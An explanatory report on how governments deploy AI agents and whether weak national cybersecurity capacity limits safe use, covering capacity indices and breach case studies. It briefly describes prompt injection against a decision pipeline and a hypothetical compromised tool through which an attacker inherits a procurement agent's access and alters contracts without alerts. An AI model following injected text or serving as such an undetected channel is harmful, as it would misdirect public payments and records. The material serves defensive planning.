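# Government cybersecurity capacity and the safe use of AI agents

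## What governments give AI agents access to, and what must be protected

A state's cybersecurity capacity is the staff, skills, tools, laws and institutions it can use to protect its computer systems. This capacity varies widely between states and between agencies of the same government. Since 2025, governments have begun giving work to AI agents, which look up records, issue documents and sometimes settle cases without an official's involvement. Agents need access to do this work, and someone has to protect that access. Some therefore worry that governments with weak security can't safely use agents for much. Whether they are right depends on what the agents do, what could go wrong, and which security tasks would prevent it.

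### What counts as an agent

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, with limited human approval of each step. The model is usually a large language model, the kind that powers chatbots. To act, it relies on tools (such as programs that search a database or send email), outside data, a memory and a planning procedure. This breakdown follows the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote jointly.

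A chatbot that only answers questions falls outside the definition of an AI agent. The US government's America.gov, which opened in September 2026, draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits and eligibility, but at launch it could not file an application, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). Someone who tampered with it could mislead the public but could not use it to change anyone's file. Other services are harder to classify. South Korea plans to open a public AI service on 15 December 2026 with a chatbot that helps with government services, including taxation, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). Asking which systems the software can change is more useful than relying on whether a press release calls it an agent.

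### What governments have let agents do

Governments in countries at every income level use AI agents. Examples include Rwanda, which the World Bank classes as low-income, India (lower-middle-income), Ukraine (upper-middle-income) and the United States (high-income). The Bank's July 2026 revision did not change any of these four classifications.

Ukraine offers an AI agent, Diia.AI, to the whole public through Diia, the state's app and web portal for public services. The agent began by issuing income certificates on the portal in 2025. According to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), users of the phone app can now type a request and receive a residency certificate, for themselves or for a child, within minutes. The agent also notifies drivers of new traffic fines and sends them a payment link. The driver still makes the payment, so the agent presumably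 needs to read the record of fines but doesn't need to be able to move money. The ministry described the app version as an open beta in May 2026.

In April 2026, the National Informatics Centre, the Indian government's IT body, launched a system in the state of Assam to handle complaints about Sewa Setu, a portal that processes more than 10,000 applications a day. *NIC Assam Launches Agentic AI-Driven Grievance Management Framework for Sewa Setu* (Sarma, 2026) describes a model that classifies each complaint and routes it to the right office, and a workflow that opens support tickets and automatically resolves routine problems such as payment reconciliation (matching money received to the application it was for). This is arguably not much of an agent, since the model only sorts complaints and fairly conventional automation software acts on them. That makes little difference to security, because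 some part of the system presumably has permission to correct payment records without anyone approving each correction, and an attacker who took control of that part would have the same permission.

The US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether medicines and medical devices may go on sale, made AI agents available to all its staff on 1 December 2025 (Mendez, 2025, *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees*). Use is voluntary, and the tasks the FDA listed include pre-market reviews, inspections and monitoring products already on sale. According to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*, a spokesperson called the tool "exploratory" and said that the agents make no regulatory decisions. The agents can still influence those decisions, because a reviewer who relies on an agent's summary of a drug application is limited to what the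 summary includes.

In Rwanda, the users are government programmers. Under a three-year agreement from February 2026, developer teams across government institutions get Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and its programming agent, Claude Code, along with training and usage credits. The Government of Rwanda presents this as a step towards AI in public service delivery. Citizens don't talk to this agent, but a programming agent commonly works with its user's access, which may include the source code of a ministry's systems and sometimes the credentials for them.

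Governments are moving towards giving AI agents more authority. The United Arab Emirates, a high-income state, requires agents in 50 per cent of government sectors, services and operations by 2028. The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) describes systems that will "make decisions and carry out authorised tasks". Fast Company Middle East reported that the first of these systems would cover tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support. Albania has also given an AI system a role in procurement. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which auditing taxes and awarding contracts do not appear to be.

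### The three things to protect

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The main risk is that someone copies them, because anyone with a copy can run the model indefinitely on their own machines without the developer's restrictions, and the owner cannot recall the copy. This applies only to weights that are secret. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a thief gains nothing by copying one from a ministry unless the ministry has trained it further on private data.

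A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is asking and what they may do. Agents need credentials for every database and service they use. If someone else gets hold of one, the harm they can do depends on what it lets them read, change or trigger before someone revokes it. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent doing its usual kind of work.

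The decision pipeline is the chain from incoming document to official decision, including the records consulted, the model, the human check and the log. An attacker can halt it or alter it, for example through prompt injection, which means placing text in material an AI system reads so that the system follows it as an instruction. If the pipeline handles payments, halting it stops them all, while altering it pays the wrong people or refuses those entitled to payment, possibly for months and in the government's name. The damage may also be slow to sort out, because when several agents share the work of approving payments, it can be difficult to establish which one introduced the error.

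Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, ties an agent's risk to the scope of its actions, their reversibility and its level of autonomy. The three losses differ clearly in how reversible they are. Nobody can undo the copying of secret weights. An agency can revoke a stolen credential within minutes of discovering the theft, but the money or records may already be gone. It can usually repair a pipeline if it kept clean backups and a log that shows which decisions to redo.

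### Where the model runs

Which of these assets a state has to guard depends on where it runs the model. There are three basic arrangements.

The simplest arrangement is to call a vendor's model over the internet. The agency's software sends text to the vendor's servers, with a key that proves the agency's identity, and gets text back. Rwanda's credits for Claude work like this. The state holds the credentials (including the key to the vendor's service) and the pipeline, and the vendor keeps the weights.

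The second arrangement is to run a vendor's model in a government-controlled cloud, which is a part of a commercial provider's data centres with its own access rules for government customers. The FDA built its agents in what it calls a "high-security GovCloud environment". The state holds the credentials, the pipeline and the cloud settings, while responsibility for the weights depends on the contract and often falls to the vendor.

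Finally, a government can run a model on its own machines, either an open-weight model or one it trained itself. It then holds all three assets and has to patch the servers.

Real systems mix these arrangements. OECD's *Diia AI Assistant* (2025) reports that Ukraine's Diia.AI combines a local system inside Diia's own security perimeter with processing in Google's cloud, and that data from state registries stays out of the cloud. Ukraine's national contact point supplied that entry, so it is the government's account of its own design, not an audit. If the account is right, Google protects the weights of its Gemini model, and Ukraine protects the registries, which hold the data an identity thief would want.

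### Security operations

Security operations are the daily work of patching, managing accounts, watching logs, responding to intrusions and restoring systems. Patching means installing the fix when a software maker announces a flaw, ideally before attackers exploit it. Managing accounts means giving people and programs the access they need and removing it when they no longer need it. Logs are automatic records of who did what on a system, and they help only if someone reviews them or responds to the alarms they trigger. Responding to an intrusion means cutting off the intruder and finding out what they reached. Restoring means bringing systems back from backups, which goes much better if staff have practiced it.

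The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that AI systems are IT systems and that organisations should secure them within their existing arrangements. Their prerequisites for using agents include least privilege (giving an account only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it), credentials that expire when a job ends, and regular tests of the incident response plan. Some of these measures require ongoing work. Expiring credentials, for example, need a service to issue new ones, and someone has to maintain that service, notice when it fails, and resist switching to a permanent password when they are busy.

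### The claim under test

With these terms in place, the worry becomes a short argument:

1. An agency can safely give an agent a sensitive task only if certain controls work: narrow credentials, monitoring, a human who can stop the agent, and a way to undo its mistakes.
2. Those controls keep working only if someone carries out routine security operations.
3. Some states do not carry them out reliably.
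4. So those states can safely let agents do less than better-defended states can.

The six agencies' guidance strongly supports the first step, calling governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites". But it complicates the conclusion, because its advice to stick to low-risk tasks applies to everyone, including well-defended organisations. The reason given is that security practices and standards for agents are still immature. Some of the limits on agents in government therefore apply however strong a state's cybersecurity is.

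The second step is open to challenge because an agency's security work may be done by people outside the agency. The Philippines is bringing AI agents to its officials while about 90 agencies join a shared system for monitoring security events, according to GovInsider's *Philippines’ DICT to integrate AI agents in the government’s digital platforms*.

Rich countries also struggle with the third step. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed officials at six German agencies and found that a new project or a new kind of data triggers a review, but there is little oversight after approval. This suits agents badly because they act continuously. Six interviews, with people recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated, can't show how common this pattern is, but it seems plausible. In the United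 States, 41 federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Over 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risks. Missing documentation is weaker evidence of a problem than missing safeguards would be, and most of these uses are probably not agents. Still, an agency that can't document its monitoring may well be doing little of it.

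A government with poor security is already exposed through its clerks' passwords and old databases. The case against using an agent should rest on the harm it adds, which may sometimes be small.

### An invented benefits agency

A hypothetical agency pays social benefits and keeps records on 2 million people. It has an AI agent that reads claimants' files, drafts decisions and can trigger payments. The agency's security team is three people who work office hours.

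If the team works nine to five on weekdays, nobody is watching during the other 128 of the week's 168 hours. The longest regular gap is the 64 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning. Someone who stole the agent's credential on a Friday evening could copy all 2 million records before the team came back by reading about nine a second, a low rate for a database.

The agency can still use its agent safely unless its weakness is a hard limit, meaning that no spending or redesign within its reach would make the task safe. In that case, it should not give the task to an agent at all. Otherwise, it can make the task safe by accepting some expense, delay or inconvenience. The night-time gap seems manageable in this way. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes at least five full-time staff, which the agency doesn't have, but it could suspend the agent's credential every evening and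 let payments wait until morning, or pay someone else to keep watch.

The distinction between a cost and a limit is not always sharp. A cost that the agency can't meet this year is a limit for now, but a bigger budget would remove it. Guarding secret model weights against the intelligence services of the strongest states may be a different kind of problem, because many governments probably could not raise enough money to do it.

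## How national cybersecurity capacity is measured, and what the scores can show

The argument under test is that some states do not carry out routine security work reliably. Two indices score countries' cybersecurity capacity across most of the world. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, publishes the Global Cybersecurity Index (GCI), and Estonia's e-Governance Academy publishes the National Cyber Security Index (NCSI). Both mostly count laws, institutions and plans. The safety of an AI agent depends on more mundane things, such as whether a ministry closed a former contractor's account, so it matters how the scores are produced.

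### How the GCI works

The fifth edition, ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), covers 194 countries (ITU's 193 member states and the State of Palestine). ITU awards up to 20 points on each of five pillars:

- Legal measures, such as laws on cybercrime and data protection.
- Technical measures, chiefly computer incident response teams (CIRTs), the national or sectoral bodies that handle cyber incidents, and frameworks for adopting security standards.
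- Organisational measures, such as a national strategy and an agency responsible for it.
- Capacity development, which covers training, school curricula and awareness campaigns.
- Cooperation with other states, between agencies and with companies.

Governments answer a questionnaire of 83 questions, one of which is unscored. They answer yes, partial or no, and support each answer with evidence such as a web link, document or photo. ITU's team checks that the evidence fits the question and gives 1, 0.5 or 0. According to ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), one supporting document can earn full marks, and 152 countries submitted a questionnaire. For the other 42, ITU researched the answers itself and asked each government to comment.

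Some questions count for more than others. ITU gave its experts a fixed budget of points to spread over the questions in a group, then averaged their choices. About 90 per cent of the experts came from governments, so the institutions under assessment largely set the weights. The score for a pillar is a weighted average, scaled to 20:

pillar score = 20 × (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ)

Here q is the mark for a question (0, 0.5 or 1), w is the question's weight, and n is the number of questions. The weights in each pillar add up to 1. The five pillar scores add up to the total, which determines the country's tier.

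| Tier | ITU's name for it | Score | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role-modelling | 95 to 100 | 46 | India, Rwanda, United Arab Emirates, United States |
| 2 | Advancing | 85 to below 95 | 29 | Albania, Canada, Philippines |
| 3 | Establishing | 55 to below 85 | 49 | New Zealand, Ukraine |
| 4 | Evolving | 20 to below 55 | 56 | Armenia, Bolivia |
| 5 | Building | 0 to below 20 | 14 | Afghanistan, Yemen |

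Because the pillar scores are added together, a country can offset a weak pillar with strong ones. A hypothetical state with 20 points each for laws, organisation and cooperation, 18 for capacity development and only 8 out of 20 on the technical pillar would total 86, putting it in Tier 2, the same tier as Canada. With full marks on the other four pillars, it would need only 5 technical points to reach Tier 2. To reach Tier 1, a country can lose at most 5 points in total, so it needs at least 15 on every pillar.

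The average score is 65.7. Countries do best on the legal pillar and worst on the technical and capacity-development pillars, perhaps because passing a law is easier than hiring and keeping a team. ITU counted 139 countries with an active national CIRT, including 89 per cent of high-income countries and 46 per cent of low-income countries. ITU reports that many of the 105 countries in Tiers 3 and 4 lack staff, equipment and sustainable funding.

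For the GCI, ITU checks whether a measure exists, not how good it is or what effect it has. Its FAQ lists "A country that scores high in the GCI is more cybersecure" as an incorrect statement.

The 2024 report also contains weak evidence that countries' commitments can differ from their practice. DNSSEC is a standard that lets a computer check that the internet address it has looked up is genuine. In November 2023, adoption was 1.52 per cent in Asia and the Pacific and 13.13 per cent in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Asia and the Pacific has eleven Tier 1 countries, while the Commonwealth of Independent States has none. The evidence is weak because it covers one protocol, averaged over whole regions, and some well-run organisations don't use it, but it does come from looking at machines instead of documents.

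### How the NCSI works

The e-Governance Academy scores countries on 49 indicators in 12 areas, which range from cybersecurity policy to military cyber defence. A country earns points on an indicator if a specific thing exists, and an expert group sets the number of points: 2 for a legal act, 2 or 3 for a specialised unit or an official cooperation format, and 1 to 3 for an outcome such as an exercise or a website. The country's score is the percentage of the available points that it earns.

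The e-Governance Academy gives points only for measures backed by public evidence. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, a government that keeps its crisis plan secret gets no points for it. This rule is sensible because anyone can follow the links and check the evidence, whereas ITU keeps the evidence it receives confidential. But a low score can mean either that a government lacks a measure or only that it hasn't published it. The Academy also has no yearly editions and changes a score whenever someone sends in new evidence, so rankings can change quickly.

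Lani reports in *Building cyber resilience* that the 154 countries in the index score highest on protecting personal data, with an average of 76.6 per cent, and lowest on cyber crisis management, with 31.82 per cent. Lani adds that many countries take part in international crisis exercises, but few have comprehensive plans or a way to call up reserves. A government would need such plans to shut down a faulty agent across several ministries at once.

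Albania ranked first in August 2026 with a score of 98.33, according to its country page from the e-Governance Academy (2026). One indicator covers whether the state requires public bodies to manage their cyber risks. Albania gets 3 out of 3 points for it, based on an article of its 2024 cybersecurity law and the law's annex. Albanian ministries therefore have a legal duty to manage these risks, but the indicator does not measure whether they do.

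### What a negative Difference means

Next to the score, the Academy shows a Digital Development Level. This is the average of the results from the United Nations' E-Government Development Index and the Network Readiness Index, both expressed as percentages. Subtracting this level from the NCSI score gives what the Academy calls the Difference.

The NCSI figures below come from one snapshot of the e-Governance Academy's table, taken before Albania rose to first place. The GCI scores in brackets come from Albanian Times' *Albania rises 23 spots in Global Cybersecurity Ranking*, the Internet Society's *Internet Resilience Index* for Armenia, and its page on Bolivia.

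| Country | GCI 2024 | NCSI | Digital Development Level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | Tier 2 (86.51) | 85.00 | 62.34 | +22.66 |
| Armenia | Tier 4 (52) | 38.33 | 66.88 | −28.55 |
| Australia | Tier 1 | 87.50 | 82.60 | +4.90 |
| Bolivia | Tier 4 (43.15) | 30.83 | 52.38 | −21.55 |

If Albania's digital level hasn't changed, its Difference is now about +36.

A negative Difference suggests that a state has put services and records online faster than it has built the institutions to protect them. Armenia, for example, received 0.8422 out of 1 for e-government from the United Nations in 2024 and rose from 64th place to 48th. If such a state adds agents, they can reach online registries, digital applications and linked databases, but the national bodies that would help after an intrusion may have little capacity. On this reading, Armenia and Bolivia should be slower than Albania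 to let agents change records.

The Difference should not be taken too literally, because it compares a country's security measures with the digital services it already has, and an agent needs certain controls to work however little else is online. In the snapshot, 54 of the 104 ranked countries have a negative Difference, including the United States (−1.29), Singapore (−1.93) and New Zealand (−24.24), whose cyber agency co-wrote the six-agency guidance on adopting agents. Togo has the highest Difference in the table, +34.57, with an NCSI score of only 54.17, because its digital level is 19.60. Its surplus would shrink as it digitised, even if its security work got no worse.

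The two indices also give conflicting results for particular countries. Qatar is in Tier 1 of the GCI but scores 40.83 in the NCSI. Rwanda, where government programmers use AI agents, is also in Tier 1 and scores 47.50. Moldova is in Tier 3 of the GCI but ranks sixth in the NCSI, with 94.17 in the January 2026 version from the e-Governance Academy (2026). The rules on evidence probably explain some of this, and different dates and questions explain more. Someone could cite the GCI to show that Rwanda is well prepared, or the NCSI to show that it is badly prepared.

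### Assessments that go deeper

Other tools exist, and Weisser Harris, Wallace and colleagues describe eight in *Global Overview of existing national cyber capacity Assessment Tools (GOAT)*. The best known tool that doesn't rank countries is the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations, from the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre at the University of Oxford. Its researchers hold discussions with officials, companies and others in the country, then place the country at one of five stages, from "start-up" to "dynamic", on each of many aspects of cybersecurity. These discussions make the model better than a questionnaire at detecting laws that nobody enforces, provided that a participant is willing to mention them.

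A regional series, supported by the Inter-American Development Bank since 2016, assesses maturity country by country in Latin America and the Caribbean. In the latest volume, the *2025 Cybersecurity Report* (2026), the bank warns that "institutional gaps are leaving public services exposed". This warning fits Bolivia's low scores on both indices.

The newest tool is the *National Capabilities Assessment Framework 2.0*, published in April 2026 by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Governments use it to grade themselves on a five-level maturity scale for each of 20 objectives, grouped into four clusters: capacity-building and awareness, cooperation, governance, and regulation. Greece, Italy and Luxembourg piloted a draft. Greece found it useful for administrations with few resources, while Luxembourg and Italy wanted it simpler. Because governments grade themselves, the results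 are better suited to planning than to comparing countries. The framework was also built to evaluate national strategies, so even an honest top grade would not show which ministries were safe.

### Whether high scores mean fewer breaches

A direct test of whether these scores predict breaches would compare each country's score in one year with its number of breaches over the next few years, adjusting for wealth, size and how attractive a target the country is. There is little good evidence of this kind. Some researchers have instead compared the National Cyber Security Index (NCSI) with digital development and found that more digitised countries tend to score higher, but this comparison doesn't include breaches.

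The main obstacle to checking capacity scores against outcomes is that breach counts are incomplete. A breach enters the statistics only if someone notices and reports it, and better-run states are likely to do more of both. If state A suffers 100 breaches in a year, detects 80 per cent and publishes half of those, its public record shows 40. If state B suffers 200, detects 20 per cent and publishes half of those, its record shows 20. B would appear safer even though it had twice as many breaches.

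Estonia, which came third in the NCSI snapshot, may have a high incident count partly because it logs incidents thoroughly. Its Information System Authority (RIA) registered a record 10,185 cyber incidents in 2025, according to its report *Cyber Security in Estonia* (2026). Most were fraud, phishing and malicious redirects, which many countries would not record centrally. A researcher who compared such counts across countries could wrongly conclude that strong institutions cause incidents.

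Attacks can also raise a country's score by prompting reforms. After hackers whom investigators linked to the Iranian state attacked Albania's government systems in 2022, the country strengthened its defences and passed a law that now adds to its score. A simple comparison would therefore show a high score alongside a serious breach, even if the reforms worked.

There is some evidence that the bias can also run the other way. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) examined publicly recorded AI failures, not breaches, in ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. It checked whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from press reports, contained any incident for each country in each year. The explanatory variable was the previous year's score on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a state has digitised its services. The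 analysis used country fixed effects to compare each country with itself over time, and a year trend to account for the general growth of AI.

Countries that digitised their administration further became less likely to have a recorded incident. A rise of 0.1 in the digitisation index went with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the probability of any recorded incident (coefficient −1.004, standard error 0.498). In a conditional logit model, the same rise was associated with roughly half the odds (coefficient −6.337, standard error 3.190). However, digitisation had no clear association with the rate of incidents per head across country-years (coefficient −0.018, standard error 0.124).

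Niu suggests that digitised administrations absorb failures internally, so fewer become public, and describes the result as "not necessarily a safer system, but a quieter one". This is possible, but the data don't establish it. The first model has 80 observations from ten countries, and its result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The second relies on six countries, because the method drops any country that had an incident every year or never had one. Better digital services might instead fail less often. The database also includes incidents at private companies, which a ministry's digital workflow can hardly hide. Niu calls the exercise a plausibility probe, which seems right.

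Counts of reported failures are hard to correct if some good administrations report more failures and others keep them quiet. If good administrations always reported more, a researcher could at least guess the direction of the error. The same problem applies to AI agents. A government with no publicly recorded agent failures may have had none, or its staff may have fixed them without telling anyone.

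The indices are still useful for judging whether a government can use AI agents safely, though a low mark is usually more informative than a high one. If a state has no national CIRT, an agency that loses control of an agent's credential has no national team to call, however diligent its own staff are. But an agency in a state that has a CIRT might still have left its servers unpatched for a year.

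### Evidence from inside agencies

Australia is in Tier 1 of the GCI, and its government surveys its own agencies every year, so its high score can be compared with what those agencies report. For the Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026), 94 per cent of federal bodies answered questions about eight basic protections, the "Essential Eight". Each protection has maturity levels from 0 to 3, and since July 2022 the government has required its core departments and agencies to reach at least Level 2 on all eight.

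Only 22 per cent of all the bodies had done so by June 2025, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Planning documents were much more common, with 90 per cent of bodies having an incident response plan and 82 per cent a cybersecurity strategy. On individual protections, 62 per cent reached Level 2 for patching operating systems, 56 per cent for patching applications, 67 per cent for backups and 46 per cent for limiting administrators' privileges. The lowest figure was 34 per cent, for multi-factor authentication (asking users for proof of identity besides a password).

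The overall figure is so low partly because of how the Directorate combines the eight. It sets a body's overall level at that of its weakest protection, reasoning that an attacker can use any gap. The GCI averages its pillars instead. If ITU used the weakest pillar, the invented state with 8 out of 20 for technical measures would score 40 out of 100 instead of 86, and fall from Tier 2 to Tier 4. The weakest-protection rule seems much better for judging whether an AI agent is safe in a particular agency, since strong backups don't stop someone from using a stolen credential.

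These figures come from the agencies' own reports. After the Directorate tightened its requirements in November 2023, the share of agencies reaching Level 2 for multi-factor authentication fell from 54 to 23 per cent in the next survey, although presumably few had removed any protection. Only 35 per cent of the bodies reported at least half of their incidents to the Directorate, so even a government that scores well has an incomplete picture of its own breaches. The Directorate doesn't publish results for named agencies, because these could help attackers choose targets, so outsiders can't tell which agencies make up the 22 per cent. But an official deciding whether to give an AI agent access to a particular system can ask about that system, and four kinds of evidence would be more useful than any national score.

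**Patching time** is the number of days between the release of a fix and its installation, measured for every system the agent can reach. It is more useful to ask about the slowest system than the average, because averages can hide dangerous delays. If an agency patches 99 servers in two days and forgets one for 200 days, its average is still only about four days. The Directorate's quarterly scans of internet-facing systems are a useful model because they don't depend on an agency's own assessment.

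An agency should have a list of every account, human or machine, with its owner, its permissions and the reason it exists. Comparing the list with the active accounts shows whether it is complete. If the list has 500 entries and the systems have 560 active accounts, at least 60 accounts have no recorded owner. AI agents make the list harder to keep complete, since each one may need an account for every service it uses.

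Ninety per cent of the Australian bodies have a central system for collecting logs, but this figure doesn't measure how many of their other systems send logs to it, or whether anyone reads them. If an agent can reach twelve systems and ten of them send their logs to the central system, log coverage is 83 per cent, and an intruder who took over the agent could work in the other two without leaving a trace in the central logs.

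A successful restoration from backups is stronger evidence of capacity than having backups. The evidence should include the date of the last full restoration test, how long it took, and how far back the clean copies go. If an agency keeps seven days of backups and discovers after ten days that someone has been altering its payment records through an AI agent, it has no clean copy left.

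## What government breaches and audits reveal about routine security work

Breaches and audits show better than national scores whether a government's staff do routine security work, but the evidence is patchy. Governments rarely publish a full account of how an intruder got in, attackers exaggerate what they took, and journalists mostly cover the worst cases. Breaches in Costa Rica, Indonesia, Morocco and Senegal became well known because they were severe, so they can show how routine security fails but not how often.

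Not all four states score low. Indonesia and Morocco are both in the top tier of the Global Cybersecurity Index, one tier above Canada.

### Costa Rica, 2022

In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti broke into the computers of Costa Rica's Ministry of Finance, copied files and encrypted systems. In a ransomware attack like this one, the attackers demand payment for the key that decrypts the victim's data and often threaten to publish what they copied.

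The security firm AdvIntel dated the first entry to 11 April and traced it to a stolen login for the ministry's remote-access service. The ministry shut down its systems on 18 April, after Conti had announced the attack, so detection took about a week. If AdvIntel is right, the ministry probably lacked multi-factor authentication or a similar control, and nobody noticed unusual activity on a valid account. The cause is less certain than the damage because it comes from a private firm's reconstruction.

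The tax portal, the customs system and the state payroll system went down. As a result, customs officers used paper and email, and many teachers received the wrong pay or none. President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on taking office on 8 May and said attackers had hit 27 public institutions. Conti demanded $10 million, then $20 million, and claimed to hold 672 gigabytes of data. After the government refused to pay, Conti published most of the data, which confirms the theft, although the size is the group's own figure.

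The tax portal came back in mid-June, about eight weeks after the shutdown, and the customs system followed later that month. In the meantime another criminal group, Hive, attacked the Costa Rican Social Security Fund, which runs the public hospitals. Staff switched off the digital health records on 31 May, and hospitals went back to paper. The emergency decree, issued three weeks earlier, had given officials more legal power, but other agencies remained about as easy to attack as before. The United States later gave Costa Rica $25 million to strengthen its defences.

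Customs could keep moving goods on paper because it still had officers who knew the procedure. An agency that had handed the procedure to an AI agent and reassigned those officers would have had to stop.

### Indonesia, 2024

On 20 June 2024, ransomware encrypted a temporary national data centre in Surabaya, which ministries and local governments shared while Indonesia built a permanent one. Officials first said that 210 public bodies had lost services, then raised the number to 282. Immigration systems failed and queues formed at airports. The attackers, who called themselves Brain Cipher, demanded $8 million, and the government refused to pay.

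According to Indonesia's National Cyber and Crypto Agency, someone began trying to disable the centre's antivirus software late on 17 June, about two days before the encryption started. An attempt to disable antivirus software on a government server should set off an alarm that someone answers, even at night. Either no alarm went off or nobody acted on it in time. The intruders may have been inside for longer than two days, since they could have entered before leaving the first trace that investigators found.

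The lack of backups did more damage. The agency's head told parliament that 98 per cent of the data in the centre had no backup. The communications minister said the centre had room for backups but let each government agency decide whether to use it, and many did not, partly for lack of money. The Indonesian government promised to make backups compulsory.

Recovery depended on what each agency had done beforehand. The immigration authority moved its system to a commercial cloud and was working again within days, while other bodies waited weeks. In early July, Brain Cipher apologised and released the decryption key for free, and officials said it worked on a sample. A senior official responsible for the centre resigned.

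### Morocco, 2025

In April 2025 hackers posted files on Telegram from Morocco's National Social Security Fund, which pays pensions and insurance benefits to private-sector workers. According to the Associated Press' *Hackers breach Morocco's social security database in an unprecedented cyberattack*, the fund confirmed that attackers had bypassed its security systems and stolen data, but called many of the posted documents "misleading, inaccurate, or incomplete". The hackers said they were retaliating for Moroccan harassment of Algeria online. Moroccan media blamed Algerian hackers, but the fund did not say who was responsible.

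The scale of the breach is less clear. Biometric Update's *Sensitive PII of millions leaked in historic Moroccan data breach* counts nearly two million individuals and nearly four million employees of about 40,000 businesses, but doesn't make clear how far these groups overlap. The files included national ID numbers, salaries and bank details. The security firm Resecurity said it had confirmed the data by checking it with its clients, which makes wholesale fabrication unlikely but doesn't show how many of the documents were altered or incomplete.

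The fund did not explain how the hackers got past its defences, so we can mostly only guess which safeguard was missing. One clue about its monitoring is that the archive of stolen files was dated 29 November 2024, more than four months before the leak. If the hackers copied the files then, the fund either failed to notice or kept quiet. The date is weak evidence because it comes from a computer clock that anyone can change, though it is hard to see what the hackers would gain by faking it.

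Neither report mentions an interruption to pensions or benefits, so the breach was apparently less disruptive than the ransomware attacks. But backups can't make leaked salaries secret again. Officials could still have helped by telling people what the hackers took so that they could watch their bank accounts. According to Biometric Update, neither the fund nor Moroccan regulators had formally notified the people affected.

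### Senegal, 2026

Senegal's Directorate of File Automation manages the country's biometric population register and issues identity cards and passports. It stopped issuing national ID cards after a breach in January 2026. Biometric Update's *Senegal data breach disrupts national ID issuance* reports that the directorate assured people their personal data "remain fully intact" and opened an investigation. The attackers, who called themselves Green Blood Group, claimed to have taken 139 terabytes of data, including biometrics and immigration files.

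CybAfriqué's *How to build a (hackable) digital ID system* puts the stolen data at 139 gigabytes, a thousand times less, and reports that the group published samples and an internal email from an executive at Iris Corporation, the Malaysian firm that makes the cards. The samples are hard to reconcile with the directorate's assurance, unless "intact" meant only that nobody had altered the register. Even that would offer citizens little reassurance, because their fingerprints can't be replaced.

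CybAfriqué also suggests that the identity authorities missed a security patch and that no other body caught the lapse, though officials have not confirmed this. A supplier of the authorities' office software released a fix for a serious flaw on 15 January, and the breach came on 19 January. The newsletter adds that the national computer emergency team was not fully functional, and that the government owed Iris money, which may have strained relations between them.

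Four days is not long to install a patch, however. The 15th was a Thursday and the 19th a Monday, so a team working office hours had two working days before the weekend. Many better-funded agencies, including plenty of Australian ones, would probably have missed that deadline too. Senegal differs from them, if the newsletter is right, in having no second line of defence.

Officials seem to have noticed quickly that something was wrong, since they shut down card production and cited a possible glitch. They publicly acknowledged the attack on 5 February, 17 days after the breach. Neither source gives the date when card production restarted.

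Weak investigative capacity may help explain why such accounts stay incomplete. INTERPOL (2026) surveyed police forces, cybersecurity units and judicial authorities in Africa and received answers from 36 of 49 countries. It found that many national units lack the staff and tools to analyse digital evidence in time. A state that can't reconstruct an intrusion will also struggle to tell whether an agent's bad decision came from its own error or from tampering.

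### Rich states suffer breaches too

This does not yet show that weak states have a special problem. The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom spend far more on security, but intruders have broken into their government systems through equally ordinary gaps.

The US Treasury learned of a breach from its supplier on 8 December 2024, when BeyondTrust, which sells tools for controlling access to computers, told it that someone had obtained a key to BeyondTrust's remote-support service. The Treasury told Congress in a letter that the intruder used the key to override the service's security, reach staff workstations and open unclassified documents. BeyondTrust warned its customers the same day, and TechTarget (2024) reports that the company had seen suspicious activity affecting a limited number of them.

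Officials blamed a Chinese state-backed group, and China's foreign ministry called the accusation "unwarranted and groundless", according to Fortune (2025). Fortune also reported that the hackers reached the computers of senior Treasury leaders. *Treasury says Chinese hackers remotely accessed documents in 'major' cyber incident* (Associated Press, 2024) notes that the department did not say how many workstations or what kinds of documents were involved. The department did say that it had no evidence of continued access. Governments in much poorer countries would recognize this kind of breach, in which a supplier held a powerful key and the agency learned of its theft from outside.

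Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026) confirmed that the department learned on 25 November 2026 of a breach in the online system companies use to apply for permits to export controlled goods. Staff took the system offline and restored it on 28 November. *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack* (Caruso-Moro and Niari, 2026) reported that the breach affected about 125,000 documents and 4,600 people and organisations. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) described unauthorised activity over several weeks by attackers who appeared to use AI-enabled tools.

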